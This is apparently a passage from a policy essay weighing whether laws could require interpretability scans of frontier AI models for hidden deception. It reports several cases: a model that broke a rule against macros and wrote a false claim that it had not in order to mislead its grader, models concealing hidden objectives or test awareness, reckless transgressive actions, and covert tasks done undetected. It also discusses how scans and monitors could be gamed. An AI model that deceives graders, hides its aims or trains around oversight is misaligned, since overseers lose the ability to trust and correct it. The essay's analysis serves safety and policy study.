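The 26% is still not an estimate of how often the model believed it was being tested. A grader that checked 50 descriptions per transcript and wrongly flagged one in 200 would mark 22% of transcripts as aware through error alone. The low rate in real conversations shows that errors are much rarer than that on ordinary text, but they may be more common on benchmark problems, which have a recognisable format. One description that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a familiar format without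 suspecting that anyone is checking its behaviour. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model stated outright, partly because 50 tokens are a tiny sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, not as absolute figures.

### Do the tools add anything to reading the transcript?

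The same researchers used the auditing game again to test whether an NLA could find the hidden objective without the training data. AI agents had previously found it with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way to search for those documents. This time, they trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text only.

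Agents with the NLA identified the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. That is a clear improvement, but agents with the NLA still failed in at least 85% of runs on a model with a planted flaw, which is well short of Anthropic's goal for 2027. The game is stricter than a test of noticing that something is wrong, because the agent has to explain why. The layer also mattered, since the output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the objective behind them. When agents could search the corpus that contained the invented documents, they found those documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing.

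In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), other researchers used NLAs to recover secret words from most of a set of models trained to conceal them. NLAs also beat a black-box baseline at detecting broader misalignment caused by further training, but they did not beat the best specialised methods.

The most discouraging result also comes from Anthropic's researchers. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. For each behaviour, the researchers edited the prompt, ran the model 30 times and measured whether the behaviour changed. They then gave another AI model the original transcript and asked it to predict the effect of the edit. Some of these predictors could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation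 oracle.

None of the tools helped a predictor beat one that read only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after repeated attempts to use the tools better. The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The output almost never stated whether one had caused the other, and it sometimes misled the predictor.

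Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple, and that a model may represent a behaviour such as deceiving a grader more distinctly. They also think the tools can be valuable for showing internal states that no other method can reach. But they warn that if Anthropic reports that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate, readers will infer that the model would not have bypassed it otherwise, and that the tools provide only suggestive evidence for that inference. They add that most such case studies don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

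### System cards and risk reports

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, has sections on cover-ups and on evaluation awareness the model did not voice. In one training episode, the task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The NLA's descriptions described the line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model did not say so in its output. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the tools also found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless actions and that interpretability indicated it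 was aware they were transgressive.

These findings carried limited weight in the overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied Mythos Preview, addresses the worry that the model behaves well only in tests mainly by citing monitoring of its real use inside the company, and secondarily by citing steering experiments. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated a range of behavioural evaluations. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic finds this somewhat reassuring but admits it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. It did not use steering in its most realistic tests. The report describes the interpretability work on earlier models as "limited"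 and as a source of further reassurance.

Anthropic based its most consequential recent decisions on evidence other than interpretability. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*. By September it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and it places the analysis of internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Its chain of thought may therefore be a weaker guide to what it is doing, which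 is a reason to analyze its internals.

In an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* on 19 October 2026, Anthropic stated that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that evidence from it "is featured in all recent system cards". The statement was part of a progress report on "Upholding Claude's Constitution", a goal named after the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In the same update, Anthropic retired that goal in its current form while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. For now, the only specific commitment it has kept from the goal is to publish the latest constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. According to the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to be conducting systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, possibly in early 2027.

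## Could the law require interpretability?

In 2025 Amodei wanted the law to require disclosure, but by June 2026 he thought disclosure was no longer enough. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have missed the ones that mattered. Transparency rules were a way to gather evidence first. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, and his main example is what Claude Mythos Preview revealed about cybersecurity.

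He would model the rules on aviation. Like an aircraft, a frontier model would have to be tested by a qualified third party, and the government could block or reverse its release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published along with the essay, sets out the duties in more detail. They would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months, and a system card for any significantly more capable model. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator to read the unredacted reports, examine the company's most capable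 models, question its staff and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

Interpretability ought to matter most for loss of control, because a model that hides its aims may pass every behavioural test. But the framework does not require interpretability. System cards would have to summarise whatever testing methods the developer used, and the evaluator's right of access does not specify activations or weights. Under one provision, however, a government agency could act against a developer whose evaluator lacked the time or access for "a high-integrity evaluation", and an evaluator might argue that assessing hidden aims with integrity requires access to more than a model's outputs.

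Amodei argues against writing a fixed list of tests into law. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he thinks minor requirements could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. A statute is also much harder to change than a company's own policy. He doesn't mention interpretability in the essay, but the objection clearly applies to a field whose tools change so quickly.

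According to its roadmap, Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who will see more of its models and internal information than outsiders usually do. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such arrangements, covering what access the evaluators need, who funds them and how they stay independent.

### What laws and bills require

Several American states already require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares both laws with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and other frameworks. It finds broad agreement that developers of frontier AI should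 identify dangerous capabilities, take measures against catastrophic outcomes and publish their safety protocols, often in redacted form.

A developer that used interpretability to assess a model would probably mention it in these documents, as Anthropic does in its system cards, but one that didn't use it could leave the subject out. Amodei's 2025 proposal was stronger because it would have required developers to disclose how they use interpretability.

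The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create a similar duty nationally. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws on access to a model's internals. When the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover activations, although it does not name them. Source code alone would be little help, since it specifies the architecture and the training procedure but not the trained weights.

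In the United States, the most ambitious proposal on access is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff similarly wants legislation to require independent monitors within AI companies, which he calls one of the most promising suggestions he has heard (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). But evaluators inside a company may still see only a model's outputs unless the law also gives them access to its activations.

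Legislators could also require developers to release small "analog" models, built like their frontier models, for outsiders to study. Many more researchers could then examine model internals, and the most valuable weights would stay secure. But a finding about the small model might not hold for the large one, and hidden aims are a worry mainly in the most capable models.

Several texts set a safety standard but leave the method open. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, also calls for state-of-the-art evaluations. If experts came to regard interpretability as the state of the art for detecting deception, the Act could require it without another vote. At present,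 a developer could argue that interpretability doesn't meet that standard, because the best tools in *AuditBench* were black-box.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave the choice of method to private verifiers. Under the July text, an organisation applying for a licence has to propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" and explain how they will keep pace with the technology. It loses the licence if technical change makes its methods obsolete. A verifier could therefore choose to use interpretability, and if interpretability became indispensable, a verifier that ignored it could lose its licence.

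Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also relies on independent verifiers but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and would let the Commerce Secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

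None of these provisions mentions interpretability or requires a model to pass an interpretability test. Hashim and colleagues do not mention such a test in any of the three federal bills. Groups campaigning for tougher rules have not made it a central demand either. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but they did not specify a method (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is affiliated with the centre that Hendrycks directs. Since none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, a state could still require a specific method.

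### Could anyone enforce a pass mark?

Suppose a state required every frontier model to pass a scan for hidden deception before release. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a fair test case because its output is the easiest to read. For different inspectors to get the same result, the rule would have to specify the layer, the prompts, the tokens to sample and the model that grades the NLA's descriptions. In Anthropic's experiments, the choice of layer and the small sample of tokens both affected the results.

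The state would also need a threshold for failing a model. Anthropic's 5% cut-off for evaluation awareness was reasonable for comparing evaluations, but it is unrelated to how much awareness would make a model dangerous. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as well when it suspects nothing. For deception, legislators would have to decide how much evidence of concealment, in what share of episodes, should keep a model off the market, and no experiment so far gives them a basis for choosing a number.

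Another problem is finding competent inspectors. An inspector would need the model's weights and a lot of computing power to build an NLA. Otherwise she would have to judge the developer's product with an NLA that the developer itself had built. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that a mature network of independent evaluators does not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of FRONTIER, argues that because "the tests don't exist yet," Congress should license private verifiers instead of funding a government body to run them.

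Inspectors also need a reason to be thorough. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors under such a system to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Interpretability would be especially vulnerable to this, because few people outside the field could tell a careful scan from a superficial one.

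Developers could train a model until it passed the scan. Amodei warned in 2025 against consulting a scan too often during training, but a pass mark would push developers to do so, since a failure would delay the product. A company that trains ten versions and releases the one with the clean scan has selected for honesty but also for whatever the scan cannot detect, even if it never intended to cheat.

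A regulator could make gaming harder by keeping its prompts and tools secret, but then a developer whose model failed could not check the result or effectively challenge it in court. Courts might well become involved, because under Anthropic's leaked draft the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would soon reject an NLA description that quoted a line missing from the text, as one did in Anthropic's experiments.

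### How much a clean scan would prove

A pass is only as informative as the scan's error rate. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 frontier models are deceptive and that honest models always pass. These figures are invented, but they show how the error rate matters. If the scan catches a share c of the deceptive models, the chance that a model with a clean scan is deceptive is

0.1(1 − c) / [0.1(1 − c) + 0.9]

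| Share of deceptive models caught | Deceptive models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 900.1 | about 0.01% |

Without a scan, the chance that a model is deceptive is 10%. A scan that catches half the deceptive models cuts that chance by a little less than half for the models that pass. A regulator that relied on this scan alone would approve one deceptive model for every 18 honest ones. With a scan that catches 99.9% of deceptive models, it would approve one for every 9,000.

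A real scan would also fail some honest models. If 100 of 1,000 models were deceptive, a scan that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones would stop 90 deceptive models and 45 honest ones. A third of the companies it blocked would have done nothing wrong. Lowering the threshold to catch more deception would usually increase that share.

Nobody knows which row of the table describes any existing tool. To measure a catch rate, researchers need models they already know are deceptive, and for now they get these by deliberately making models deceptive. The only naturally deceptive models they know about are ones somebody has caught, so the count leaves out any that every method missed, because those look like honest models.

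Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on invented documents, for example, may leave a distinctive trace that deception learned gradually in ordinary training would not. Planted flaws may also be harder to find, because *AuditBench* trained its models specifically not to confess. Without a good collection of natural cases, no one can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, or by how much.

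Establishing a high catch rate takes many test models, even when the flaws are planted. *AuditBench* has 56 models. If a tool found the flaw in every one, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 95% of such flaws. Demonstrating a 99.9% catch rate with the same confidence would take about 3,000 models without a miss. These figures treat each model as an independent test, but *AuditBench*'s 56 models share only 14 hidden behaviours. The work would also have to start again for a new generation of models if the tool's performance on the old ones did not carry over.

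### Would a mandate help anyway?

A mandate might do good even if the scan were unreliable. Developers decide how much to spend on interpretability, and competition gives them reasons to spend less. DeepMind's team has given up on complete reverse-engineering, and Anthropic has retired the public goal under which it reported its interpretability work. Those decisions may be sensible, but no law would stop a developer from abandoning the field. A legal duty would prevent that and guarantee demand for better tools, which could attract companies and researchers who now see no market for them.

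A mandate would also give regulators evidence that behavioural tests miss. When an NLA indicates that a model suspects a test but has not said so, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6, an examiner has reason to check whether the model is behaving well because it thinks it is being tested. Such findings can justify more testing, even if a scan that finds no problems proves little. They need careful interpretation, though, because Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools did not help predict what had caused a model's behaviour.

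A mandate may create demand for the wrong tools, because a developer that must pass a scan wants one that is cheap and easy to pass. Bullock's worry about auditors applies to toolmakers too. A company could run the minimum required scan, file the results and change nothing. Because few people have the skills, this work would often occupy researchers who could otherwise be developing a better method.

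False assurance is a more serious danger. A government certificate would replace a 5.3% chance of deception with the word "passed", and customers, investors and officials would see only that word. If they then monitored the deployed model less closely, the scan could leave everyone less safe than no scan. Interpretability is an imperfect safeguard, and it is useful only while people keep the others in place.

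A mandate could also fix one technique in law. Legislators writing a mandate in 2024 would very likely have chosen sparse autoencoders, then the best-known tool. In March 2025 DeepMind found that a simple probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and in May 2026 Anthropic introduced NLAs. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, longer than the 14 months between those two developments. FRONTIER's rule on obsolete methods handles this problem much better than naming a technique would.

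A mandate would help mostly by making developers look inside their models and report what they find. The worst risks come from making approval depend on the results. A legislature could therefore require developers to use current interpretability methods, publish the results and let outside evaluators repeat the work, without counting a clean result towards approval. Some companies would still treat this as paperwork, but developers would have less reason to train a model to fool the methods, and a suspicious result would still give the regulator grounds to investigate.
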